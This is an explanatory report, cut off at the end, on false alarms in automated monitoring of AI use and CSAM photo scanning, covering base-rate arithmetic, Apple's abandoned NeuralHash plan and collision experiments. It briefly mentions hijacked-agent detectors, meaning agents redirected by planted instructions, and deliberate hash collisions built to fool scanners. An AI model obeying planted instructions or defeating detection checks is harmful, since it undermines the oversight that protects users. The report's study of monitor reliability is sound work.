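# False alarms, collisions and wrongful accusations in the automated monitoring of AI use

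## What automated monitors look for and how a flag becomes an accusation

Automated monitoring of AI use means using software to check what people type into AI systems, what the systems produce, what data developers train them on and how customers use large amounts of computing power, for anything that the law or a company's rules forbid. Companies rely on software because no staff could read the traffic of a service with hundreds of millions of users. A *monitor* is any automated system that does this checking and raises flags. A *flag* marks an item, an account or a customer that may be in breach. It becomes a *false accusation* only when someone acts on it and blocks, suspends, reports or investigates an innocent person or organisation.

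Such systems have been used longest outside AI, to scan private photos and messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI companies have adopted many of the same tools and reporting channels, along with some of their problems.

### Known material and new material

Monitors detect forbidden material that is already known by matching fingerprints. A *perceptual hash* is a short image fingerprint designed to be the same or close for images that look similar. For example, a black-and-white copy of a colour photograph should keep the original's fingerprint (ekr, 2022, *End-to-End Encryption and the EU's new proposed CSAM Regulation*). By contrast, a cryptographic hash, which software uses to verify files, changes if a single bit of the file changes.

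*Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes how a service can detect forbidden images. An organisation that lawfully holds the images computes their fingerprints and gives the list to the service. The service computes the fingerprint of whatever its users upload and checks it against the list. It never has to store the forbidden images, which matters because possessing them is a crime in many countries. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash are fingerprinting methods of this type.

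In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, keeps the list. It also runs the CyberTipline, the clearing house where US law requires providers to report such material, and works with the police on the reports. The Internet Watch Foundation has a similar role in Britain.

Fingerprint matching can go wrong through a *collision*, where two visibly different items have matching fingerprints. Collisions can be natural, arising by chance, or deliberate, caused by someone altering an item. The list can also be wrong if it includes an innocent picture.

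Matching against a list doesn't work for messages or for pictures that nobody has catalogued, so companies use a *classifier*, a trained model that scores new content for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. The developer shows the model examples of forbidden and harmless content until it can separate them, much as spam filters are trained. Abelson and colleagues note that both methods have a false-positive rate above zero, but their typical mistakes differ. A natural collision can involve a picture of anything. A classifier tends to err on content that resembles the forbidden category, so the people it wrongly flags have often done something that is hard for software to distinguish from the offence.

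Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, made 15,079 reports to NCMEC from January to June (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614, or about five in six, came from fingerprint matches against a list, and 2,018 came from a classifier for new images. Language models are now used for some of this work too. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, includes "reasoning models" with classifiers and fingerprint matching among the systems it uses to find violations. A language model that judges a conversation is acting as a classifier, so the same measures of error apply to it.

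### What AI companies watch

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes monitoring at most of the points where it can be done. The company checks uploads against fingerprints from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, and then runs Thorn's classifier on the uploads to find new images. In a letter posted by the office of US senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI adds that it also checks all image uploads across its products against fingerprints from NCMEC's Take It Down programme, exempting only customers who meet strict requirements.

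Prompts and outputs are harder to separate. Some users upload an abuse image and ask for a detailed description of it, and detecting the upload stops the reply. Others try to draw the model into sexual role-play or stories involving minors, where there may be no image and the breach is in the text that the user and the model write together. OpenAI also searches its training data, removes abuse material from it and reports what it confirms. A false flag there may remove a harmless picture from a dataset without anyone losing an account.

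A cloud provider watching for forbidden uses of its chips may have no prompts or pictures to read, only records of how many chips each customer ran, for how long and in what pattern. In that case it flags a customer rather than a piece of content.

### One flag, followed to the end

Suppose a parent uploads a photograph of a toddler on a beach to a chatbot and asks for help with the lighting. A classifier mistakenly gives the picture a high score. The system flags the picture only if the score crosses a threshold set by the company. Lowering the threshold catches more offenders but also flags more innocent parents. What happens after a flag depends on the system. Google's Content Safety API, one of the tools listed for developers in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, turns the score into a priority for human review. In other systems, the chatbot simply refuses the request.

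The company also decides how many flags, and of what kind, it takes to treat the user and not just the picture as the problem. OpenAI's child safety team reports every instance of abuse material to NCMEC, including requests as well as uploads, and bans the account at once. OpenAI gives more leeway to businesses that build apps on its models. It tells them about the offending user and lets them ban that person, but it bans a developer who doesn't fix a persistent pattern. Wrongly banning a developer could cut off a company and all its customers.

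A person often reviews a flag before the user is punished. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from a group that makes free safety software, states that organisations can get access to a new OpenAI image classifier only if they have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Reviewers can still approve a false flag or dismiss a true one. Even when a reviewer correctly clears a beach photograph of a child, a stranger has still looked at it. At OpenAI, human experts see material only after a classifier has flagged it. This keeps most conversations private, but it also means that their reviews cannot be used to measure how much the classifier missed.

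The next step after review is a block or suspension, which may be temporary. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), users who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT will get a warning and lose the conversation and access for 24 hours. If they try again, they face longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A day's suspension is an annoyance for a wrongly flagged user, but a permanent ban can mean losing work stored in the account. Some companies let banned users appeal. The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals in which the company reverses its decision.

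In the last step, the company refers the case to outside authorities. Abuse images go to NCMEC and from there to the police, while threats of violence can go to the police directly. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was detained for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the replies, the police judged the conversation after seeing only half of it. Nobody outside the case can yet say whether the accusation was false or the referral helped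 protect the boy. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a Florida woman who now faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

A correct flag can also lead to too little action. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether it warranted a referral to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they saw no credible and imminent planning, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister. About eight months after the flag, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The software had detected the first account, but the reviewers did not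 refer it, and OpenAI discovered the second account the suspect then used only after her name was public.

### What "99% accurate" can mean

Each step has its own errors, so a single accuracy figure is rarely enough. Four measures are clearer, and a hypothetical monitor that examines 100,000 items shows how they relate.

| | In breach | Innocent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
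| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of examined items that are in breach, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. The *detection rate* is the share of items in breach that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of items not in breach that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in breach, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

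The maker of this monitor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, because it sorts 98,991 of the 100,000 items correctly and leaves 99% of innocent items unflagged. Yet about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. A monitor that never flagged anything would sort 99.9% of items correctly and catch no offenders. Someone else might use "99% accurate" to mean that a monitor detects 99% of offenders, which doesn't measure how often it flags innocent people. A flagged user would want it to mean that 99% of flags are right. To meet that standard while catching 90 offenders in this population, a monitor would have to raise less than one false flag among 99,900 innocent items.

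Published results mix these measures. When OpenAI released its new image classifier in November 2026, it estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This is a relative gain in precision, which could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. Partners who tested the tool reported different measures, according to Newsroom America. At fal, a platform for image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This figure is the precision for high-confidence flags only, and the remaining 28% may not all have been innocent. SafetyKit found a detection rate of 90% for cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends on the company's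 banning rules as much as on the classifier.

Even so, this is more information than the field used to get. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to detect new abuse images, and that the classifiers' makers were reluctant to publish evaluations.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per image, per account or per report after human review. The best-known attempt to keep these three rates separate was designed for a system that was never put into use.

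### Apple's plan of 2021

In August 2021 Apple proposed to scan the photos that customers were uploading to iCloud, its online storage, for known abuse images. Part of the scan would run on the phone, which made it a form of *client-side scanning*. Such scanning checks content on the user's own device, before the device encrypts or uploads it, against a list or model of forbidden material.

Apple (2021) set out the steps in a review of the system's security. The phone would compute the NeuralHash fingerprint of each photo on its way to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list. The phone could not read the result, which it would seal in a "safety voucher" and send with the photo. Apple's servers could open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account had passed a threshold, initially set at 30 matches. The phone would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count matches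 below that number. Past the threshold, Apple would test the matched photos again with a second, independent fingerprint, chiefly to catch pictures deliberately altered to cause a collision. Apple's reviewers would then look at low-resolution copies and, if these showed abuse, disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

The system was designed to keep occasional false matches on single images from adding up to an accusation, with a target of less than one wrongly flagged account in a trillion. Reviewers were deliberately asked to decide only whether the pictures showed abuse, not whether they were on the list, so an innocent picture listed by mistake should not have led to an accusation.

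Abelson and colleagues credited Apple with using some of the best people in the field but still judged the result neither secure nor trustworthy. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) recounts. Apple explained why in an August 2023 letter to a child safety group. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reprints the letter in full. Apple had concluded that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It feared *scope growth*, the extension of a monitor to purposes, content or recipients beyond those it was introduced for. It also cited evidence from other platforms that scanning had caught parents who had only shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

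### How far the comparison with AI holds

Photo scanning and AI monitoring both search enormous volumes of material for very few offences, and in both, a process that begins with a score can end with the police. When AI monitoring looks for abuse images, it also uses the same tools and the same clearing house as photo scanning. Lessons from photo scanning about error rates, reviewers and appeals should therefore apply fairly directly to that part of AI monitoring.

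The encryption argument against Apple's planned scanning mostly does not apply to chatbots. Apple's critics objected to a search of private devices, whereas a chatbot's servers already have to process a prompt to answer it. But chatbot monitoring also lacks the protections Apple designed. Apple's phones would have carried the match threshold inside the operating system, where outside researchers could check it, and Apple would have learned nothing about an account with a few stray matches. An AI company that scans on its own servers can read the whole conversation, change its thresholds whenever it likes, and keep its model private. It can also compare patterns across many accounts. Abelson and colleagues count this as a real advantage of scanning on servers because it makes detection more reliable.

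The larger difference is that AI companies have no list to match against for most of what they forbid. A reviewer can usually settle what a photograph shows by looking at it, but deciding whether a conversation reveals a credible risk of violence requires a judgement about the future, and the standard for that judgement changes. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed a target, means and timing, and that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. Only the criteria have changed, not the conversations in that account, and under the looser criteria OpenAI will presumably also refer some people who would never have hurt anyone. They are hard to count even afterwards, because a person who does nothing after a police visit may have been harmless or may have been stopped. Rijo points out that OpenAI disclosed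 more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 but not how many led to arrests or charges.

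## The arithmetic of rare offences

The base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate are enough to work out what share of a monitor's flags are right, even when a company doesn't disclose how its referrals turned out. Suppose one in 100,000 conversations with a chatbot is in breach, and a monitor flags 99% of those and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Judged by those two rates, the monitor looks very good. These figures are invented to be easy to follow, and real base rates vary a great deal between services and offences.

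### Why only one flag in 100 is right

Out of ten million conversations, 100 are in breach, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 that are not in breach. Only 99 of the roughly 10,099 flags are therefore correct, a precision of 0.98%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability into its reverse. A laboratory test measures how likely a flag is if the conversation is in breach. Anyone deciding what to do about a flag needs to know how likely a breach is, given the flag. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate,

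precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The numerator, bd, is the share of all conversations that are in breach and flagged. The denominator adds (1 − b)f, the share that are innocent but flagged. Here bd is about 0.00001 and (1 − b)f is about 0.001, a hundred times larger.

The flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a breach by d/f, which is 990. But those odds started at 1 to 99,999, so after the flag they are only about 1 to 101. People who look at the 99% and forget the one in 100,000 are committing what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

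Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small site's machines write a million log records a day and suffer two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is then two records in 100,000. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught them all but had a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the share would be about 2%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms.

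The same is true of the chatbot monitor. Raising its detection rate from 99% to 100% leaves precision at about 1%. Cutting its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises precision to 9%.

### The error rate that 90% precision needs

Solving the formula for f gives the false-positive rate that a monitor needs in order to reach a chosen precision P:

f = bd(1 − P) / ((1 − b)P)

For 90% precision in the example, f would have to be 1.1 in a million, about 900 times lower than the monitor's actual rate. For 99% precision, it would have to be one in ten million. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor has a high detection rate, f has to be about as small as the base rate for half the flags to be right.

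Developers can easily miss this problem, because their test sets usually contain a far higher share of offences than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for monitors that try to predict misconduct by AI agents, gives an example that assumes 8% of queries in real use are malicious. A monitor that judges 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones correctly would then be right in only 44% of its flags. At the same 8%, the chatbot monitor would be right in about 99% of its flags, up from the original 1%, solely because offences would make up a larger share of the traffic.

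In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven published evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents, meaning AI programs that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in what they read. In the test sets that mixed attacks with innocent cases, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained themselves gave a hijacked session a higher score than an innocent one about 88% of the time. But its precision, the share of flagged sessions that were in fact hijacked, was only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were hijacked, and would be 0.4% if 0.1% were.

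They also found that precision depended on which innocent sessions the detector saw. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when the innocent sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard cases that resembled attacks. A monitor's false-positive rate therefore depends on the population it monitors. A chatbot that many crime novelists use will probably produce more false flags per conversation than one that helps people with their taxes, even if both use the same monitor.

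### Adding a second check

Few developers can make a classifier 900 times more selective without losing most of its detections. A company can instead add a second check and act only when both flag the same activity. The pair's false-positive rate is the first check's rate multiplied by the share of its false flags that the second check also flags.

Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, and their errors are independent. Then the pair wrongly flags 0.1% of 0.1% of innocent conversations, or one in a million. Detection falls to 98%, and precision rises from 1% to 91%.

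Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag an innocent conversation that the first check flagged than any other innocent conversation. This is a strong assumption, because a thriller scene containing a detailed murder plan can trigger two classifiers for the same reason, especially if their developers trained them on similar examples. If the second check also flags half of the first's false flags, precision is only 2%. If it flags a tenth of them, precision is 9%. To find out how much a second check helps, a developer should therefore test it on innocent conversations that the first check flagged, since its error rate on ordinary conversations is very weak evidence of how it will perform on these.

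Apple planned a second, independent fingerprint for the same purpose. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the second fingerprint must also be secret to protect against deliberately altered pictures, because otherwise an attacker might make an image that matches both. Apple meant to run the second fingerprint on servers, which would have made it harder to attack and easier to replace.

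Other ways of combining detectors can produce more false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble that merges the results of several. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags are correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher.

### Examining fewer people

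A company can also raise the base rate by running the monitor only on accounts it already has reason to suspect, such as a complaint from another user. If one conversation in 100 in that group is in breach, the original monitor reaches a precision of 91% without a second check. It also wrongly flags far fewer people, because it never examines most users' conversations.

This approach misses offenders about whom nobody has complained. The reason for suspicion also has to be different from what the monitor measures. If a company selects accounts because they mention weapons, and the monitor also reacts to mentions of weapons, the false-positive rate within that group will be much higher than 0.1%, and a flag will add little to what the company already knew.

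### Apple's thirty matches

A low error rate per conversation can still produce a high error rate per account. If one innocent conversation in 1,000 is flagged, a user who has 1,000 innocent conversations can expect one false flag and has a 63% chance of at least one. A company that suspended people after a single flag would eventually suspend most of its regular users.

Requiring several flags helps a great deal if the errors are independent. The chance that the same user collects ten false flags is about one in nine million. But a user with 10,000 conversations will get ten false flags on average, and has a 54% chance of getting at least ten. A fixed threshold is therefore harsher on heavy users, and it also misses offenders who break the rules only once or twice.

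Apple dealt with the heavy-user problem by choosing its threshold for a photo library larger than any that its customers actually had. It assumed that one innocent photo in a million would falsely match the list, a deliberately worse rate than the one it had measured. In a library of a million innocent photos, then, the expected number of false matches is one. If false matches are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. When the average is λ, the chance of exactly k matches is

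e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, about 37% of such libraries have no false match, another 37% have one and 18% have two. The chance of thirty or more is about 1.4 × 10^−33. Apple's target was one in a trillion, or 10^−12, so a threshold of fifteen matches would have been enough for this library. Educated Guesswork notes that the library size Apple had in mind can be calculated from its figures, but does not calculate it. A threshold of thirty meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos.

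All of this assumes that photos collide independently, but photos in the same library often don't. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, which tend to share a fingerprint, so if one collides with an entry on the list, the others may well collide too.

In the extreme case, the million photos consist of bursts of thirty, and every photo in a burst has the same fingerprint. The library then contains about 33,000 different scenes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of colliding. The average number of false matches is still one, but they come thirty at a time, so about one library in thirty crosses the threshold.

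Even a customer with a single burst of thirty such photos has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold because of that burst alone, which is a million times Apple's target of one in a trillion. Among a billion customers like that, about 1,000 would cross it. In practice, some photos in a burst would differ enough to get another fingerprint, and Apple would have checked a second fingerprint and used human reviewers before reporting anyone.

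Errors can also cluster by the kind of picture. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Sarah Jamie Lewis (2021) objected that a hash meant for images in general may not work equally well on all of them, and that Apple had revealed almost nothing about the photos in its tests. Someone who photographs one subject in one style might have a much higher error rate than average across a whole library. Lewis also noticed that Apple had kept the right to lower the threshold later, as long as it still met the one-in-a-trillion target. If Apple had replaced its cautious assumption with the rate it measured, three in 100 million, the same calculation for 5.8 million photos would have allowed a threshold of nine, and bursts of nine similar photos are much more common than bursts of thirty.

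A user's conversations also cluster by subject. A novelist who spends a month on one thriller may draw thirty flags for the same fictional murder. A company that treats them as thirty separate pieces of evidence is counting one mistake thirty times. It would do better to group flags on the same subject and count each group once.

### How large a test has to be

To claim 90% precision in the chatbot example, a developer has to show a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Even a test with no false flags can't show this unless the test is huge. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false flags in n innocent conversations is (1 − f)^n, or approximately e^(−nf). This chance falls to 5% when nf reaches about 3, so a test of n innocent conversations with no false flags rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n.

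Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and stated it for n above 30.

If a monitor flags none of 1,000 innocent conversations, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%, but the test is too small to confirm the invented monitor's rate of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a million takes three million innocent conversations with no false flags, or about 4.7 million with one. Apple found no false matches when it tested some 500,000 pornographic pictures, which shows only that the rate for such pictures is probably below six in a million. That limit is six times the rate Apple assumed when it set the threshold.

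The developer can run the monitor on all three million conversations and have people check only the ones it flags. Measuring the detection rate is harder, because three million ordinary conversations contain about 30 breaches, and finding the ones the monitor missed would mean reading every conversation. Developers usually write or collect breaches for the test instead, and these may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

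The rule also requires test items that are independent and resemble what the monitor will see in use. Three million conversations from a few thousand people contain much less information than three million independent ones. Lewis considered even Apple's 100 million photos a small sample, given that WhatsApp was handling 4.5 billion a day in 2017. The volume of later traffic doesn't weaken the statistical bound, which depends only on n. But a sample can miss a rare kind of picture altogether, and a large service may still handle millions of that kind. Lewis's other point, that false matches depend on the length of the list, is stronger. If the list doubles, the rate of chance matches roughly doubles, and the old test no longer applies.

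The opposite mistake is to treat the ceiling as the best estimate. Suppose a developer tests the monitor on 30,000 innocent conversations and sees no false flags. The ceiling is then one in 10,000, which gives a precision of 9%. The actual precision could be 9% or over 90%, and the test result doesn't show which. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds in later decisions can backfire. It recommends using other knowledge about the likely rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

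### Estimating the base rate from flags

Predicting a monitor's precision requires the base rate, which a company can often estimate only from the monitor's own flags. In the example, the monitor flags 0.101% of all conversations. Someone who assumed every flag was correct would conclude that about one conversation in 1,000 is in breach, which is about a hundred times the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. Flags come from two sources, real breaches and innocent conversations, so the share of conversations that the monitor flags, m, is

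m = bd + (1 − b)f

Solving for b, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in its own notation, gives

b = (m − f) / (d − f)

With the example's exact figures, m is 0.00100989. Subtracting 0.001 and dividing by 0.989 gives back one in 100,000.

But this subtracts one number from another that is almost the same. If the company believes that f is 0.099% when it is really 0.1%, its estimate of the base rate doubles. If it believes that f is 0.101%, the estimate falls below zero. Both errors are 1% of f, which would be typical even after a test on ten million innocent conversations, with about 10,000 false flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) pairs the corrected estimate with a confidence interval and shows how to divide up the hand-labelled examples to make the interval as narrow as possible.

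*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often peer reviewers make similar points, sets the result to zero whenever the flag rate falls below the false-positive rate. In monitoring, such a zero would mean that offences are too rare for the monitor to measure, and would not be evidence that there are none. The correction also fails if the monitor flags nothing, as happened in one of the cases in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check the work of AI agents. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the correction becomes unstable when a monitor barely separates guilty from innocent, because d − f is then close to zero.

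*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a random sample. If 0.1% of views are in breach and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the violations it finds are false. Pinterest corrects its estimate for these errors when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level, or when the model's labels differ too much from people's. It estimates the model's error rates on random samples of the same traffic, because a convenient test set will misstate them if risky content is harder to judge.

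When Pinterest's specialists reviewed the false positives, they found mostly borderline material and little that was plainly harmless. That is reassuring for a company that wants to track what its users see, but banning someone for posting a borderline picture that the rules allow would still be a false accusation.

### When a flag justifies acting

How precise a flag must be depends on what the company does next. Let p be the probability that the person is guilty, C_fp the cost of punishing an innocent person and C_fn the cost of missing an offender. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_fn. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting is the cheaper choice when

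p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The rule comes from work on classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others, especially Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The table applies it to three responses. The cost ratios are illustrative, and the last column uses the base rate and detection rate from the chatbot example.

| Response | C_fp : C_fn | Act if p exceeds | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
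|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block one reply | 1 : 200 | 0.5% | 1 in 500 |
| Suspend the account | 1 : 1 | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Report to the police | 10 : 1 | 91% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the chatbot blocks a reply to an innocent user, the user can rephrase the question, but the company can't take back a harmful answer. Blocking is therefore reasonable even when 99 flags in 100 are wrong, and the invented monitor is good enough for it. The monitor is far from good enough for suspensions, which may cause an innocent user to lose work and access. An offender may just open another account, so C_fn should include only the harm that the suspension would have prevented. For police reports, the table uses the ratio from the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

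Some people would reject that ratio where lives are at stake. Someone who thinks that missing a killer is 1,000 times worse than sending the police to an innocent person's door would set the threshold at 0.1%. The monitor's flags are correct 1% of the time, well above that threshold, so by this reasoning the company should report all of them, about 100 innocent people for every guilty one. After the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a company might understandably reason like this.

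There are two problems with that reasoning. First, the p in the rule has to be the probability of the event that the report would prevent. For a threat of violence, that event is an attack, which is much less likely than a breach of the usage policy. Second, each false report does more harm as the number of reports grows, because officers who receive 100 false reports for each true one will have less time to investigate the true one.

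Precision is also an average over all flags. If 91% of a monitor's flags are right, those that only just crossed its threshold may be right half the time, so the case against the people they flag is much weaker than the average suggests. A company that follows the cost rule should apply it to the probability that each flag is right, which requires scores that match real frequencies.

There are responses to an alarm between punishing the user and doing nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive when there are few hackers, while ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and it proposes responding with what it calls waiting-time policies. For companies that monitor AI use, waiting mostly means having a person review the alarm.

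### Reviewers' time

If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, its monitor produces about 10,100 flags a day. Reading them at two minutes each takes 337 hours, which would occupy about 56 people for six hours each. With a billion conversations a day, the company would need about 5,600 readers. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) makes a similar calculation for private messages, where an error rate of 0.01% over a billion messages means 100,000 extra alerts for people to check. The society, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open and secure internet, argues that a scanner shouldn't count as technically feasible if it makes more errors than the police can process.

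The arithmetic of rare offences also applies to reviewers, who make mistakes too. Suppose they judge 99% of flags correctly, whether the person is guilty or innocent. Each day they would confirm 98 real breaches and mistake 100 innocent conversations for breaches, so about half of their accusations would be false. To reach 90% precision, they could wrongly confirm no more than about one innocent flag in 900, which would be hard for someone with two minutes per conversation.

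Frequent false flags may also make reviewers trust flags less. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson found no such experiments with computer security staff, so it is uncertain how far this finding applies to other settings. But 99 in 100 of the flags the chatbot's reviewers see would be false, and the reviewers would probably sometimes dismiss a true one out of habit.

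A monitor can raise few enough flags for its reviewers to check them all, and most of those flags can still be false. In Axelsson's example, 100 false alarms a day might be manageable, but with only two real intrusions a day, the precision is 2%. Similarly, if the chatbot company could review 1,000 flags a day and lowered its false-positive rate to 0.009% while still detecting 99% of breaches, its reviewers could keep up, but nine flags in ten would still be false.

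If the company can't improve the monitor, it has to leave some flags unread. Reading a random 1,000 of the 10,100 would find about ten of the day's 99 detected breaches. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would find more if the scores rank conversations well. The company could also let the software act without review. That would clear the queue but leave precision at 1%. Based on the figures in the table, that is high enough to justify blocking a reply, but nothing harsher.

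## Experiments on image fingerprints: chance and deliberate collisions

Companies and researchers have published estimates of how often image fingerprinting wrongly matches pictures, ranging from one picture in 50 billion to three in four. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things and come from tests that compared different pictures.

### Apple's own test

Apple compared 100 million photographs that did not show abuse with the fingerprints of NCMEC's collection. People inspected the matches and found three false ones. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 in 100 million. Even the upper figure is less than a tenth of the one in a million that Apple assumed when it chose its threshold of thirty matches, so the test was large enough to support that assumption for a broad mixture of photos.

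Apple's other test, in which about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced no false matches, was too small to confirm the assumed rate. A test of that size would produce no false matches 61% of the time if the true rate were one in a million, and 8% of the time if it were five in a million. Adult pornography is probably the closest legal substitute for the pictures on the list, so Apple had the least evidence about the photos for which a false match would be hardest to explain away.

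Apple also didn't disclose how many fingerprints the list contained. Without that number, nobody can work out how likely two given pictures are to collide.

Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a blog post from a computer-vision company, describes a search for matching fingerprints among the 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet, a public collection that researchers use to train image software. Most of the matches were copies of the same picture with a different size, crop or watermark. Two pairs were real collisions, in which a nail had the same fingerprint as a ski and a hatchet had the same one as a nematode worm. Both pairs had single-coloured backgrounds.

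Roboflow reported a rate of two in two trillion pairs, but this counts every pair twice. The collection contains about one trillion distinct pairs, so the rate is about two in a trillion. At that rate, a photo compared with a million entries has about two chances in a million of a false match. If pictures on the list collided with ordinary photos as often as ImageNet's pictures collide with each other, Apple's measured rate would correspond to a list of only about 15,000 entries. Roboflow's rate is based on only two collisions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more.

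### 200,000 celebrity portraits

The most detailed independent test is *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They computed NeuralHash fingerprints for 202,599 photos of celebrities, then blurred the photos in four ways, partly because abusers often blur faces to hide who they are. A sixth set contained pictures without people. They looked for pairs of visibly different pictures with identical fingerprints, and didn't count a pair if they couldn't decide whether the pictures were different.

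| Pictures | False collisions | Similar pictures missed | Effective bits | Share colliding in a set of a million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No people | 0 | – | – | – |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 65% | 30.7 | 0.06% |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 66% | 30.6 | 0.06% |
| Only the face blurred | 6 | 77% | 31.9 | 0.03% |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 58% | 27.2 | 0.65% |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 47% | 26.0 | 1.48% |

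Roboflow had already shown two natural collisions in NeuralHash, though Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe theirs as the first. They found far more than Roboflow did and explained why faces are a problem.

A NeuralHash fingerprint has 96 bits, each 0 or 1. It separates pictures best if each bit is 1 for about half of them and if knowing one bit doesn't help to guess another. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces 61 did. Many bits also tended to agree or disagree with each other. The first collision among the unblurred faces came after about 70,000 photos, but it should have come after about 12 trillion if the lopsided bits had been the only problem. Portraits share features that affect the fingerprint, so their fingerprints fall in a small part of the available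 range.

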